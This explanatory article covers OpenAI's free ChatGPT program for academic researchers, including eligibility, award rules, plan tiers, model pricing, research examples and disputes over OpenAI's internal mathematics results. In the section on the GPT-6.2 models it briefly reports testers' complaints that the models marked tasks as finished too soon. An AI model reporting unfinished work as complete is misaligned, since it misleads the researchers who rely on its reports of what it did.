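# OpenAI's free ChatGPT access for academic researchers

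## The program and the tools it gives away

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is an OpenAI program that gives university scientists free use of the company's paid products for up to a year. OpenAI announced it on July 29, 2026, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, offering access to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers through 2027. Axios reported in *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* that each would get a year of access roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month. On November 16, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 people and, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, offered 50,000 new grants. Each grant provides the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan for one researcher and up to two collaborators. Researchers who won awards in the pilot, the program's first phase, keep their earlier terms, but new applicants no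 longer get them.

The pilot had taken in 20,000 researchers from 33 countries by the November announcement, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. Many scientists were using ChatGPT without the program's help. In July, OpenAI counted roughly 1.3 million people a week using it for advanced science and mathematics, including people outside universities. The program's enlarged target equals about 15% of that group.

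Plus and Pro are plans for individuals that differ mainly in usage limits and access to the strongest models. In May 2026 OpenAI charged $20 a month for Plus, which it recommended for lighter use, and $100 for the cheapest version of Pro, which had limits five times as high as Plus. It now sells Pro at $100, $200 and $500 a month. OpenAI recently doubled the allowance for agent work on the $100 and $500 plans but not on Plus, according to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. At list prices, a year's seat (one person's account) was worth $2,400 in the pilot and is worth $240 under the November terms.

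### What participants can use

In ChatGPT, a person types a question or uploads a file, and a language model replies. Codex began as a coding tool for software developers. It writes, debugs and runs code and analyzes the results, which makes it useful to anyone whose research involves data. By July, more than five million people used Codex every week, and more than a million used it for work other than software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

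In the same July 9 announcement, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which applies Codex's technology to longer projects that produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. It can use a user's files and connected apps and work for hours. In a newsletter for universities, *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education*, OpenAI said that the user usually sets a goal, then the software proposes a plan, gathers material and carries out the steps, pausing where it needs guidance or approval. OpenAI suggests that academics use it to find funding, prepare grant applications, review literature and draft manuscripts.

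Deep research is a feature for questions that need many sources. It can collect information from hundreds of websites, and researchers can restrict it to particular kinds of source, such as scientific journals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Pilot participants got an expanded version of it and larger context windows, which let the model take in more text at once.

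Two kinds of add-on adapt these products to research. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of job. At launch, OpenAI offered more than 75 skills for the life sciences, including genomics, single-cell analysis and protein modeling. The ready-made skills are heavily weighted toward biology, so a geneticist will probably find more of them useful than a geologist will. A connector links ChatGPT to an outside service. There are connectors for scientific literature, public genomic and clinical databases, satellite imagery, computational notebooks and reference managers such as Zotero. OpenAI also promised training at several levels and access to specialists who help researchers fit the tools into their existing work.

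Scientists in the pilot often used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks. OpenAI's economists classified more than 580,000 research messages from 1,819 participants. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 27%, 智东西 reported.

### How an agent handles a research task

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often parts of words. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and each token takes time on expensive computer chips. OpenAI therefore charges software developers by the token and gives subscribers a usage allowance instead.

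An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a code runner or a search engine. The model produces only text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the tools that the model's output calls for and feeds back the results. The harness also assembles the context, which is the text the model works from at each step.

Suppose a geneticist gives Codex a paper about a gene and asks whether that gene is active in every human tissue. The model first outputs a short plan and a command to download a public dataset. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the context. The model then writes an analysis script, which fails when the harness runs it because a column has an unexpected name. With the error message in the context, the model writes a corrected script that produces a chart for each tissue. The geneticist still has to judge whether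 the dataset and the statistics suit the question.

Stirling Churchman, a professor of genetics at Harvard Medical School, described something similar in an OpenAI video. According to the trade publication R&D World, she gave a model a scientific paper and about ten minutes later had histograms for practically every tissue. This anecdote comes from OpenAI's own publicity, and it includes the time it took to get the histograms but not the time it took to check them.

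A task like this uses many more tokens than a single question because the model has to take account of a growing context at each step, though OpenAI has found ways to avoid repeating much of that processing. OpenAI warns that complex tasks in ChatGPT Work may use more of a subscriber's allowance. A researcher who mostly asks questions may hardly notice the move from Pro to Plus, while one who runs agents on large datasets is likely to reach the limit much sooner. OpenAI estimated that work that would take a person four hours or more made up nearly 7% of requests in July among the heaviest users in each field, and 3.5% among everyone else.

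### The models at launch and the models now

The first participants got the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI had introduced a new naming system for these models in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), in which the number marks a model's generation and the name marks its tier. Sol was the flagship, Terra the balanced model for everyday research and Luna the fast, cheap one. The pilot also included Sol Pro, a version of Sol for difficult queries and long-running tasks. Techzine noted at the time that ordinary Plus subscribers already had Sol, so the advantage of a Pro-level award was Sol Pro and the higher limits.

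OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, up from 72.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol Pro, the best model in the package, did less well in biology, solving 31.5% of the tasks in GeneBench Pro, a test of complex biological data analysis.

OpenAI has replaced its top models more than once since then. It introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, Keverenge (2026) attributed this run of releases to an effort to deliver flagship performance at a fraction of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on November 17, the day after OpenAI expanded the program. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work, so the name Sol no longer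 refers to the top model, as it did in July.

| Model | OpenAI's description | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Flagship | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (July) | Balanced, everyday | $2.50, then $2.00 from July 30 | $15.00, then $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July) | Fast and affordable | $1.00, then $0.20 from July 30 | $6.00, then $1.20 |
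| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Hardest projects | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | Everyday work | $2.00 | $10.00 |

These are the prices developers pay. The July 30 cuts, which OpenAI announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), also helped subscribers, because Terra and Luna began using less of their allowance in Codex and ChatGPT Work. An agent task that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $4.80 on GPT-6.2 Astra, $1.20 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $3.10 on GPT-5.6 Sol at its July price, without any discount for text the system has already processed. Real costs also depend on how many tokens each model needs to finish the task.

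Participants can very likely use the newest models, within limits. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that both models became available in ChatGPT Work and Codex to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users on the day of release, and the new awards consist of Plus seats. However, OpenAI names no models on its help page, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, and warns there that models and features can differ in the workspace it sets up for researchers. A researcher on a new Plus seat should probably not count on the successors to Sol Pro, because OpenAI lists its Pro models as part of the Pro plans, with weekly message limits.

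OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists. It bases this partly on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, where Astra scored nine percentage points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Keverenge reported that early testers complained about unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models marked as finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that the experience could be better. These faults do the most damage in long agent tasks, where nobody is watching each step.

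### OpenAI's other support for science

The program gives accounts to individual researchers and their collaborators. ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI launched in 2024, is a plan for whole universities, with security controls and a dashboard that shows administrators how people use the service. Where a university already has Edu, OpenAI arranges the free access through the university's workspace. The University of Georgia's *ChatGPT Edu Plans and Features Comparison* lists Edu's usage limits as comparable to those of Plus. If the same holds elsewhere, the change from Pro to Plus could matter a good deal to researchers whose campus already pays for Edu, because a Plus award adds little to what they have, whereas a Pro-level award would have added a lot.

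The Researcher Access Program instead provides credits for OpenAI's API, which lets researchers send requests to a model from their own software and charges by the token. R&D World describes the credits as support for qualifying projects. A psychologist who wants to ask a model the same 10,000 questions under controlled conditions needs the API, because typing them into ChatGPT would be impractical.

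Two larger efforts work through institutions. NextGenAI is a $50 million initiative that supports a consortium of research institutions. The Genesis Mission belongs to the US Department of Energy, which wants to combine AI with federal scientific data, supercomputers and laboratories and so double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. One week before it announced the program for academics, OpenAI set out its contribution in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026):

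- $4 million in Codex access for about 2,000 researchers at national laboratories and universities, or some $2,000 each
- $3 million in API support for two research campaigns, one on high-temperature superconductors and one on which scientific problems AI can already advance using existing knowledge, data and computation
- up to $10 million in API usage for which participating researchers pay $2.5 million

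Selected national laboratory researchers also get GPT-Rosalind, a bioscience model, and some get early access to other models or to advanced cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI put no dollar value on these.

### What the $250 million covers

OpenAI describes the program as part of a commitment of "more than $250 million through 2027" to support outside research, which it says includes NextGenAI and the work with the Genesis Mission. NextGenAI accounts for $50 million. The Genesis offers come to $14.5 million counting only the discount on API usage, or $17 million counting that usage at full price. That leaves more than $180 million for the free accounts and anything else the commitment covers. OpenAI did not break down this remainder in its July announcement.

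List prices give a rough estimate of the accounts' value. A year of Pro at $200 a month for 100,000 people would have cost $240 million, and adding NextGenAI alone brings the total to $290 million. OpenAI may have valued the accounts below list price, expected many of them to continue into 2028, or planned to spend well over $250 million. Under the November terms, if the 20,000 pilot researchers hold Pro-level seats and the remaining 180,000 places all go to people on Plus at $20 a month, a year's access has a list value of about $91 million, for twice as many people.

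The program's list value differs from its cost to OpenAI, which pays for inference only when participants use their accounts. A laboratory also cannot spend that value on a microscope or a postdoc's salary. The priced Genesis items are access to OpenAI's own products, and SiliconANGLE describes NextGenAI as $50 million worth of AI resources. OpenAI did not say in July how much of the $250 million is cash.

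## Who can apply, how places are awarded and how long they last

OpenAI has twice changed how it awards places since opening the program. In July it offered Pro-level accounts to teams of up to five people at one university. Twelve days later it had far more applications than places, so it started a waitlist and announced a lottery. In November it switched to smaller awards on the Plus plan and began giving them out in the order people apply.

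| | July 29 launch | August 10 change | November 16 expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall target | 100,000 people | 100,000 people | Up to 200,000 people |
| Size of the round | 10,000 seats | 10,000 seats | 50,000 grants, up to 150,000 seats |
| How OpenAI chooses | Approves individual applications | Lottery among eligible applicants; newcomers join a waitlist | First come, first served among eligible applicants |
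| Seats per award | Up to five | Up to five | Three |
| Where collaborators work | Same institution as the applicant | Same institution as the applicant | Any eligible academic institution |
| Plan | Roughly Pro | Roughly Pro | Plus |
| Length of award | One year | One year | Up to 12 months |
| Applications | Open from July 29 | Waitlist only | Open from November 23 |

### What an applicant needs

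Applicants must be research faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible academic institution in a country that OpenAI supports. On its help page, OpenAI also requires them to have published research in the past three years in mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science, chemistry and materials, biological sciences, or Earth and planetary sciences. They must plan to use ChatGPT for academic research. OpenAI does not guarantee approval, even for applicants who meet all these conditions.

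Axios named only six of the seven fields when the program launched, omitting Earth and planetary sciences. OpenAI does not seem to have added that field in November, because *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), the company's study of the pilot, compared participants across all seven.

The publication test appears to have become easier. In a memo on August 27, the University of Oklahoma (2026) told its faculty that applicants had to submit a paper they had written or co-written that had appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv in the previous three years. These websites host preprints, which are papers that scientists put online, usually before other experts have reviewed them for a journal. Most mathematicians and physicists could easily meet that test because their fields routinely use arXiv, but an engineer or a geologist who published only in journals could fail it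 despite an excellent record. OpenAI now asks only for published research, so a journal article should be enough, although the help page does not specify what OpenAI accepts as proof.

Applicants also have to prove where they work. In the pilot, they signed in with a university email address and confirmed their affiliation through SheerID, a company that checks whether people qualify for offers restricted to groups such as teachers or students. They then filled in a short form about their research and how they planned to use ChatGPT. Collaborators had to verify their affiliation too.

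Under the November terms, an approved researcher receives an email with a link for setting up a workspace, the shared area in ChatGPT that holds the team's accounts. The researcher has to open the link while signed in with the exact institutional address on the application. Researchers who set up their own workspace then go through a checkout like that of a paying customer. OpenAI advises them to check that the promotion and the amount due match their offer before they confirm payment. A researcher who misses a mistake here could end up paying for a subscription. Once the workspace exists, the researcher invites collaborators at their own academic addresses.

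### Who cannot apply

Students cannot apply on their own. The University of Oklahoma told its faculty that students could join the pilot by invitation only, and the November rules still restrict applications to faculty and postdocs. A doctoral student therefore needs a supervisor or colleague to apply for an award and include them as a collaborator. Each award now covers two collaborators, down from four.

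Many students probably got into the pilot this way. Liao and colleagues divided participants into three age groups, the youngest being 18 to 29. Few people that young have faculty jobs, and many are still working on their doctorates.

The job requirement also excludes many professional researchers. Staff scientists, laboratory technicians and research software engineers who are neither faculty nor postdocs can take part only as someone's collaborator. Scientists at companies and independent researchers cannot take part even as collaborators, because OpenAI requires collaborators to have an academic affiliation.

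The list of fields leaves out the humanities and social sciences, and the expansion did not add them. Historians, economists and legal scholars therefore cannot apply under their own fields, though some whose work overlaps with a listed field may qualify. For instance, a psychologist who publishes on the biology of the brain could reasonably claim to work in the biological sciences. The list does not name medicine either, but OpenAI seems to treat at least some medical research as biology. In its account of the expansion, EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) gave the example of Shuqi Li of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, who is looking for drug targets that could shorten tuberculosis treatment.

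The current status of the rule about institutions is less clear. At launch, OpenAI accepted only recognized, degree-granting colleges and universities with a high level of research activity. This excluded faculty at colleges devoted mainly to teaching, even if they publish regularly. OpenAI did not apply the rule strictly in every case. The two institutions it named as already having access in July were the École normale supérieure in France and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which grants no degrees.

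The current help page refers only to an "eligible academic institution" and does not repeat the July definition. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule or simply left out the details. The Malayalam-language Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) described the offer as one for researchers at selected institutions, which suggests that OpenAI still selects them. A chemist at a teaching college may want to check whether the college qualifies before applying.

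That chemist could now also get access by invitation. In the pilot, all collaborators had to belong to the applicant's own institution, but OpenAI now lets an approved researcher invite people from other academic institutions. A professor at a large university could therefore give a seat to a co-author at a small college. OpenAI's help page lists no field or publication requirement for collaborators, which suggests that a biologist could invite a historian of science. However, people who rely on an invitation need to know someone who has a grant and a spare seat.

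### The lottery and its odds

OpenAI had planned to start with 10,000 people over the summer. By August 10 it had received more than 13,000 applications, which it said represented up to 65,000 seats. It said it would fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants, and that those not selected would remain eligible for later rounds. Anyone who applied after August 10 joined the waitlist.

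The figure of 65,000 assumes that each of the 13,000 applicants would bring four collaborators. In that case, the 10,000 seats were enough for 2,000 teams, or about 15% of applications. With three people per team, OpenAI could have accepted about 3,300 applications, or 26%. If every applicant had worked alone, it could have accepted 77%. Eligible applicants had better odds than these percentages, because the 13,000 included some people whom OpenAI would have rejected before the draw.

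The pilot then grew to 20,000 participants, twice the size of that first draw. If they had all come from the original 13,000 applications in teams of five, about 31% of applications would have succeeded. The true rate could be higher or lower, since teams varied in size and some people got access through their institutions. The 15% figure is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of the odds in the August lottery, not as the share of applicants who eventually got in.

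### Why OpenAI dropped the lottery and the Pro plan

OpenAI replaced the lottery in response to feedback from researchers, according to EconoTimes. A lottery makes planning difficult because a laboratory head deciding in August how to analyze a year's worth of data cannot rely on a tool the team may not get. Under the new system, eligible researchers who apply early enough have a good chance of getting a place and do not have to wait for a draw.

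Awarding places first come, first served is unfair in its own way, because it favors people who hear about the program early, perhaps because their university circulates memos as Oklahoma's did, and who have time to apply at once. In a lottery, someone who applies on the last day has the same chance as someone who applied in the first minute. Applications opened on the Monday of Thanksgiving week, when many academics in the United States were traveling or finishing a term's teaching. Researchers already on the waitlist had a further advantage, because OpenAI promised to email those who qualified with instructions for activating their accounts before applications opened to everyone else.

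How much this matters depends on how scarce the grants turn out to be. The 50,000 grants are almost four times the number of applications in the first wave, which brought in roughly 1,100 a day. If new applications arrived at that rate and all succeeded, the grants would last about six and a half weeks, until early January 2027. They could run out sooner, because the program is now better known and people on the waitlist had priority, or later, because the offer is less generous than it was in July.

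OpenAI moved to Plus because most pilot participants would have stayed within that plan's usage limits, EconoTimes reported. Under the larger plan, it was paying for capacity that many people did not need, and the company said the change would let it reach more research teams. At list prices, a full award has fallen from $1,000 a month to $60.

The argument is reasonable, since a new team gains more from an account than a light user loses from lower limits. But "most" could mean 55% of participants or 95%, and the lower limits hurt heavy users of agents. Usage during the pilot may also understate later demand, because the pilot covered only a few months and people tend to find more demanding uses for a tool as they learn what it can do.

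OpenAI's help page lists no way for new applicants to request more than Plus. A team with heavy usage might be able to spread it over several grants, since postdocs can apply in their own right. A professor and two postdocs from one laboratory could in principle hold three grants, with nine seats in total. OpenAI mentions no limit per laboratory, though it can turn down any application.

### What the headline numbers count

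OpenAI said in July that its total for the program would include collaborators as well as award winners. The November figures work the same way, since 50,000 grants of three seats each make 150,000. Fewer than 200,000 researchers will therefore win awards under the announced total of 200,000, and many of the people who get free access will be students or colleagues whom the winners invite.

OpenAI has doubled the number of people it hopes to reach, but it has more than doubled the number of research teams, mostly by making each team smaller. If every team had used all five seats, the July target of 100,000 people would have required only 20,000 successful applications, whereas the November round alone allows 50,000.

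These are all upper limits. A recipient who invites nobody fills only one of three seats, so 50,000 grants could bring in 50,000 to 150,000 people. With the 20,000 in the pilot, the total would be 70,000 to 170,000, at least 30,000 short of 200,000. OpenAI could make up the difference through universities or another round, and it has said that feedback from participants will shape future rounds. 智东西 reported the target as more than 200,000 researchers, but OpenAI said "up to" 200,000.

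### How long access lasts

OpenAI planned to keep adding people to the program through 2027, and each award lasts for up to 12 months from its own start date. Axios reported at launch both that academics would have free access "through 2027" and that participants would get a year of access, which is consistent only if the first statement describes the program and the second describes each award. A team that started in August 2026 can expect to lose access in August 2027. If OpenAI were still making year-long awards in December 2027, the last would run until December 2028.

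For researchers who set up their own workspace, the period begins when OpenAI activates the approved researcher's account. All the seats in a grant then end on the same day, regardless of when collaborators joined. If a professor's account starts on December 1, 2026, a doctoral student invited the following June gets about six months of access. A professor who already knows who will use the other two seats therefore gets the most use from them by filling them at once.

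On its help page, OpenAI describes no way to renew an award. A three-year project needs a plan for its second and third years, such as a paid subscription, a university account or a different tool.

### Access through a university

At universities that already have ChatGPT Edu, administrators assign the free seats and send the invitations, so researchers do not set up their own workspace. If access is slow to arrive, the researcher has to contact the university's workspace administrator, although OpenAI offers an email address for people who cannot find out who that is.

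For researchers who get access through their university, the 12 months begin on the date in the university's order form, which is its agreement with OpenAI for the service. If the IT department takes six weeks to send an invitation, the researcher could lose six weeks of the award. Someone who sets up a workspace alone does not run that risk, because the period cannot begin before the account exists.

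Researchers at a campus with Edu may also find it harder to include outside collaborators. OpenAI's current three-seat offer lets researchers invite people from other institutions, but OpenAI explains this in its instructions for those who set up their own workspace. It does not say whether a university must admit outsiders to a workspace that the university manages. A researcher at a campus with Edu who hopes to share a grant with a colleague elsewhere may want to ask the administrator first.

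## The case that free access spreads the benefits of AI in science

In its July announcement of the program, OpenAI wrote that the benefits of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, should not be "concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs." It argued that science advances when researchers ask the right questions, test new ideas and build on each other's discoveries, and that researchers know the questions in their own fields best. OpenAI therefore said its strategy was to give them capable tools rather than choose which problems deserve attention or "try to solve them all ourselves." It also hoped to learn from participants where its models fall short.

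Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same case on X. He wrote that OpenAI would soon have models that speed up science considerably, and that its best course was to "empower scientists," according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's push into research labs explained*.

The argument also assumes, though OpenAI left this mostly implicit, that price keeps capable tools from researchers who would use them well. This was more plausible under the pilot's terms than it is now. At list prices, a full pilot award was worth $12,000 a year, a serious expense for many laboratories, but a full award is now worth $720. A well-funded laboratory can easily afford that, but a doctoral student paying out of pocket or a department in a country with small research budgets may not be able to.

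The more than 13,000 applications submitted in 12 days in the summer are weaker evidence for this premise than they seem. They show that researchers wanted free accounts, but some applicants were probably already paying for ChatGPT, and for them the program saves money without giving them anything new. The people for whom price matters most also can't always apply, since students need an invitation and the July rules favored universities with a high level of research activity.

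### How scientists were already using ChatGPT

OpenAI's main evidence in July was that scientists had taken up ChatGPT in large numbers. Each week, roughly 1.3 million people used it for advanced science and mathematics and sent about 8.4 million messages. That is about one message per person per day, so many were probably light users. OpenAI also wrote that within six months mathematicians had gone from using it occasionally on isolated problems to using it more regularly, and that a growing number of papers acknowledged ChatGPT's contribution.

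Noga Alon, a Princeton University mathematician who has solved dozens of Paul Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that these models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done."

OpenAI also cited requests for tasks that would take a person four hours or more. These made up nearly 7% of requests from the top 20% of AI users in each field, compared with 3.5% from their peers. OpenAI concluded that the researchers who use these tools most are taking on more ambitious work.

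The figures fit that conclusion, but they do not establish that more access makes anyone more ambitious. A physicist building a large simulation will send more and longer requests than a colleague polishing a manuscript, whatever plan either of them has. The comparison is still a useful guide to demand. Even among the heaviest users, about 93% of requests were for shorter tasks, which suggests that a modest plan would cover much of what scientists ask for.

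### What researchers have done with the tools

The best-documented of OpenAI's examples is a proof in theoretical computer science. Saha, Xu and Ye (2026), in *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH*, studied the problem of finding the two points in a large set that are furthest apart. The obvious method compares every pair, which takes time proportional to n² for n points. Faster methods exist when the points have few coordinates, or dimensions. Their running time grows roughly as n^(2 − c/d), where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. If c were 1, the exponent would be 1.5 in two dimensions but 1.99 in a hundred, so the advantage over comparing every pair nearly disappears.

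Chen proved in 2020 that this loss is unavoidable when the number of dimensions grows with the number of points at a certain, extremely slow rate. Saha and colleagues extended the result to essentially any rate of growth, however slow. Their theorem depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that one basic logic problem can't be solved much faster than by trying every possibility.

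The three researchers, all at the University of California San Diego, described in unusual detail how they used AI. They gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro links to Chen's paper and to OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. They asked it to use the proof idea from the disproof to improve the bound in Chen's paper. The researchers called this prompt "essentially the only mathematically meaningful input from the authors."

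The pairing worked because both problems were limited by a shortage of small prime numbers. Chen's proof packed strings of bits into whole numbers and needed a separate prime for each bit in a block, which made the numbers too large. OpenAI's disproof had used larger number systems in which a single ordinary prime splits into many factors. With that technique, a few small primes could replace many separate ones.

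ChatGPT did not find the proof on its first attempt, so the researchers told it to keep trying. They also had it repair the manuscript using criticism from other AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Google's Gemini. In later rounds, they used Codex to manage this process. Another AI tool, Aristotle, then translated the central lemma into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The Lean version assumes three standard results from number theory. The researchers validated the proof, substantially edited it and took sole responsibility for its correctness.

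This case supports OpenAI's view that specialists should choose the questions, because the human contribution at the start was to see that one paper might help with another. However, the team published in June, before the program existed, and used a Pro model. The case is evidence of what the tools can do for academics who have them, but a researcher on a new Plus seat may not have the current equivalent of that model.

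Another of OpenAI's examples is Arthur Porto, an assistant curator at the Florida Museum of Natural History. He works with a team that uses AI tools to turn photographs of specimens into searchable databases, EconoTimes reported. The team also built a three-dimensional model of a butterfly that reproduces the changing colors of its wings. If the museum makes such a database public, the benefits could spread well beyond the account holder, because biologists elsewhere could search the collection without traveling to Florida.

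The tuberculosis project is at an earlier stage. Shuqi Li is exploring whether ChatGPT can connect laboratory data with patient data to help find drug targets. These data are usually stored in separate files, so combining them is a sensible task for an agent. Li's team would still have to test any target in the laboratory, and EconoTimes reported no drug target so far.

OpenAI also pointed to Rogerio Jorge, a physicist whose team uses AI to develop open-source software for designing fusion devices. Companies and national laboratories use that software, so improvements to it reach people with no connection to the free-access program.

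OpenAI chose all of these examples, and companies are more likely to announce successes than failures. Little of the evidence comes directly from participants. Those in the pilot study estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. Saha and colleagues' account is more informative because it reports the failed first attempt as well as the result.

### What OpenAI's own researchers use

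If the aim is to keep the benefits of AI from concentrating in a few companies, it makes sense to compare participants with researchers at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices developers pay. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day.

These amounts had risen very quickly. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, read the median for late March from OpenAI's chart as $14 a day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median token use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Much of the growth came from agents that work in parallel or while their users sleep. By August, the research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour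 days of agent work for every day of human work.

| | Monthly amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plus seat (new awards) | $20 | Subscription fee |
| Pro-level seat (pilot) | $200 | Subscription fee |
| Median OpenAI researcher, August 2026 | More than $12,600 | Tokens at developer prices, over 21 working days |
| Top tenth of OpenAI researchers, August 2026 | More than $147,000 | Tokens at developer prices, over 21 working days |

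At face value, the figures put the median OpenAI researcher's usage at 630 times the price of a Plus seat. One day of that usage would be worth as much as two and a half years of Plus.

Subscription fees and amounts calculated at developer prices measure different things, though. A flat fee buys an allowance that could be worth much more than the fee at developer prices, but subscribers who never reach their limits use only part of it. OpenAI does not pay list price for its own inference either. Its cost is running the chips, plus the value of whatever else it could have done with them. The $600 therefore measures volume in dollars, and nobody was billed that amount.

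Correcting for this would narrow the gap but probably not close it. If a Plus allowance were worth ten times its fee at developer prices, the median OpenAI researcher would still use 63 times as much as a participant who used all of it. The two would be equal only if OpenAI gave each Plus subscriber more than $12,000 of tokens a month for $20.

A gap in token use also doesn't necessarily mean a gap in discoveries. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, and much of their agents' work is writing code and running experiments on AI models. A field biologist might not need four agents running overnight. Even at OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with metrics like these.

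In the newsletter The Rundown AI, Zach Mink argued that frontier labs have an advantage because they get powerful models early, which gives them time to learn how to work with them, and have the inference budgets to use them at scale. He added that the size of the advantage is hard to measure. The program helps with the budget gap, at least for people who would otherwise have had no subscription, but participants still get only models that OpenAI has released.

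### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Early access matters little to outsiders in most sciences, because OpenAI does not run a tuberculosis laboratory or a butterfly collection. In mathematics, however, a model can do much of the work without any equipment, so OpenAI can compete directly with the academics it supports.

On August 1, three days after announcing the program, OpenAI posted *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. On August 28, it started training another internal model. By September 21, that model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

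On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the same model, which was still unreleased. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that the manuscripts formed 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal."

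OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day and revised 14 others, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026). A proof in one withdrawn paper used +1 where its own conventions required −1, and the other two withdrawn papers relied on the same construction. About 42% of the main results came with material in Lean.

In July, OpenAI said it would not try to solve *all* scientific problems itself, and offered this as a reason to trust its approach. Ten weeks later, it was choosing mathematics problems by the thousand and solving hundreds of them with a model that no participant could use. This did not literally break its word, since 4,000 mathematics problems are a small part of science. But a doctoral student who had spent two years on one of the solved problems would have learned from a public repository that it was solved, and the student's free account would have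 been little help in solving it first.

OpenAI's advantage came mainly from having the model, and also from being able to try it on thousands of problems and publish the successes. It got roughly one family of results for every 11 problems it tried. Constantin reported that each result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, and OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the developer rate for Sol. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes, but an academic could have afforded the computing for most of the other results if the model had been on sale.

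The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI had helped to assemble, had already warned of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field." In guidelines issued on September 29, it asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. The panel's host, the Institute for Advanced Study, already had free access when OpenAI announced the program. More than two dozen Fields medalists had also signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

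### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI followed the panel's advice on how to publish the results but refused to stop the testing. It said it had to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields faster. This is partly reasonable. A company can only tell whether a model is good at research mathematics by testing it on research mathematics, and problems with known answers are a poor test because the model may have seen the solutions in training. It is less clear that a test requires 4,000 open problems, since a few dozen would probably have shown what the model could do and left more for everyone else.

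A stronger reply is that the advantage does not last. The Astra model behind the August results was still internal when OpenAI posted them, but the company introduced GPT-6 Astra to the public in September. In October, OpenAI said it was working to release the newer model responsibly too. If academics usually get each model within a few months, the program spreads the benefits after a delay. The delay may hardly matter to a biologist, but it matters more in mathematics, where credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first and a few months was long enough for hundreds of results.

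OpenAI can also say that it shared the results freely. Anyone can read the manuscripts, cite them and build on them, and the company promised to keep every earlier version public so that readers can follow the corrections. Saha and colleagues' proof shows the benefit. The three academics took a technique from a proof that OpenAI had published and used a model that OpenAI sold to settle a question in a different field. If OpenAI had left the Erdős conjecture to others, the academics would have had to wait for someone else to find the technique.

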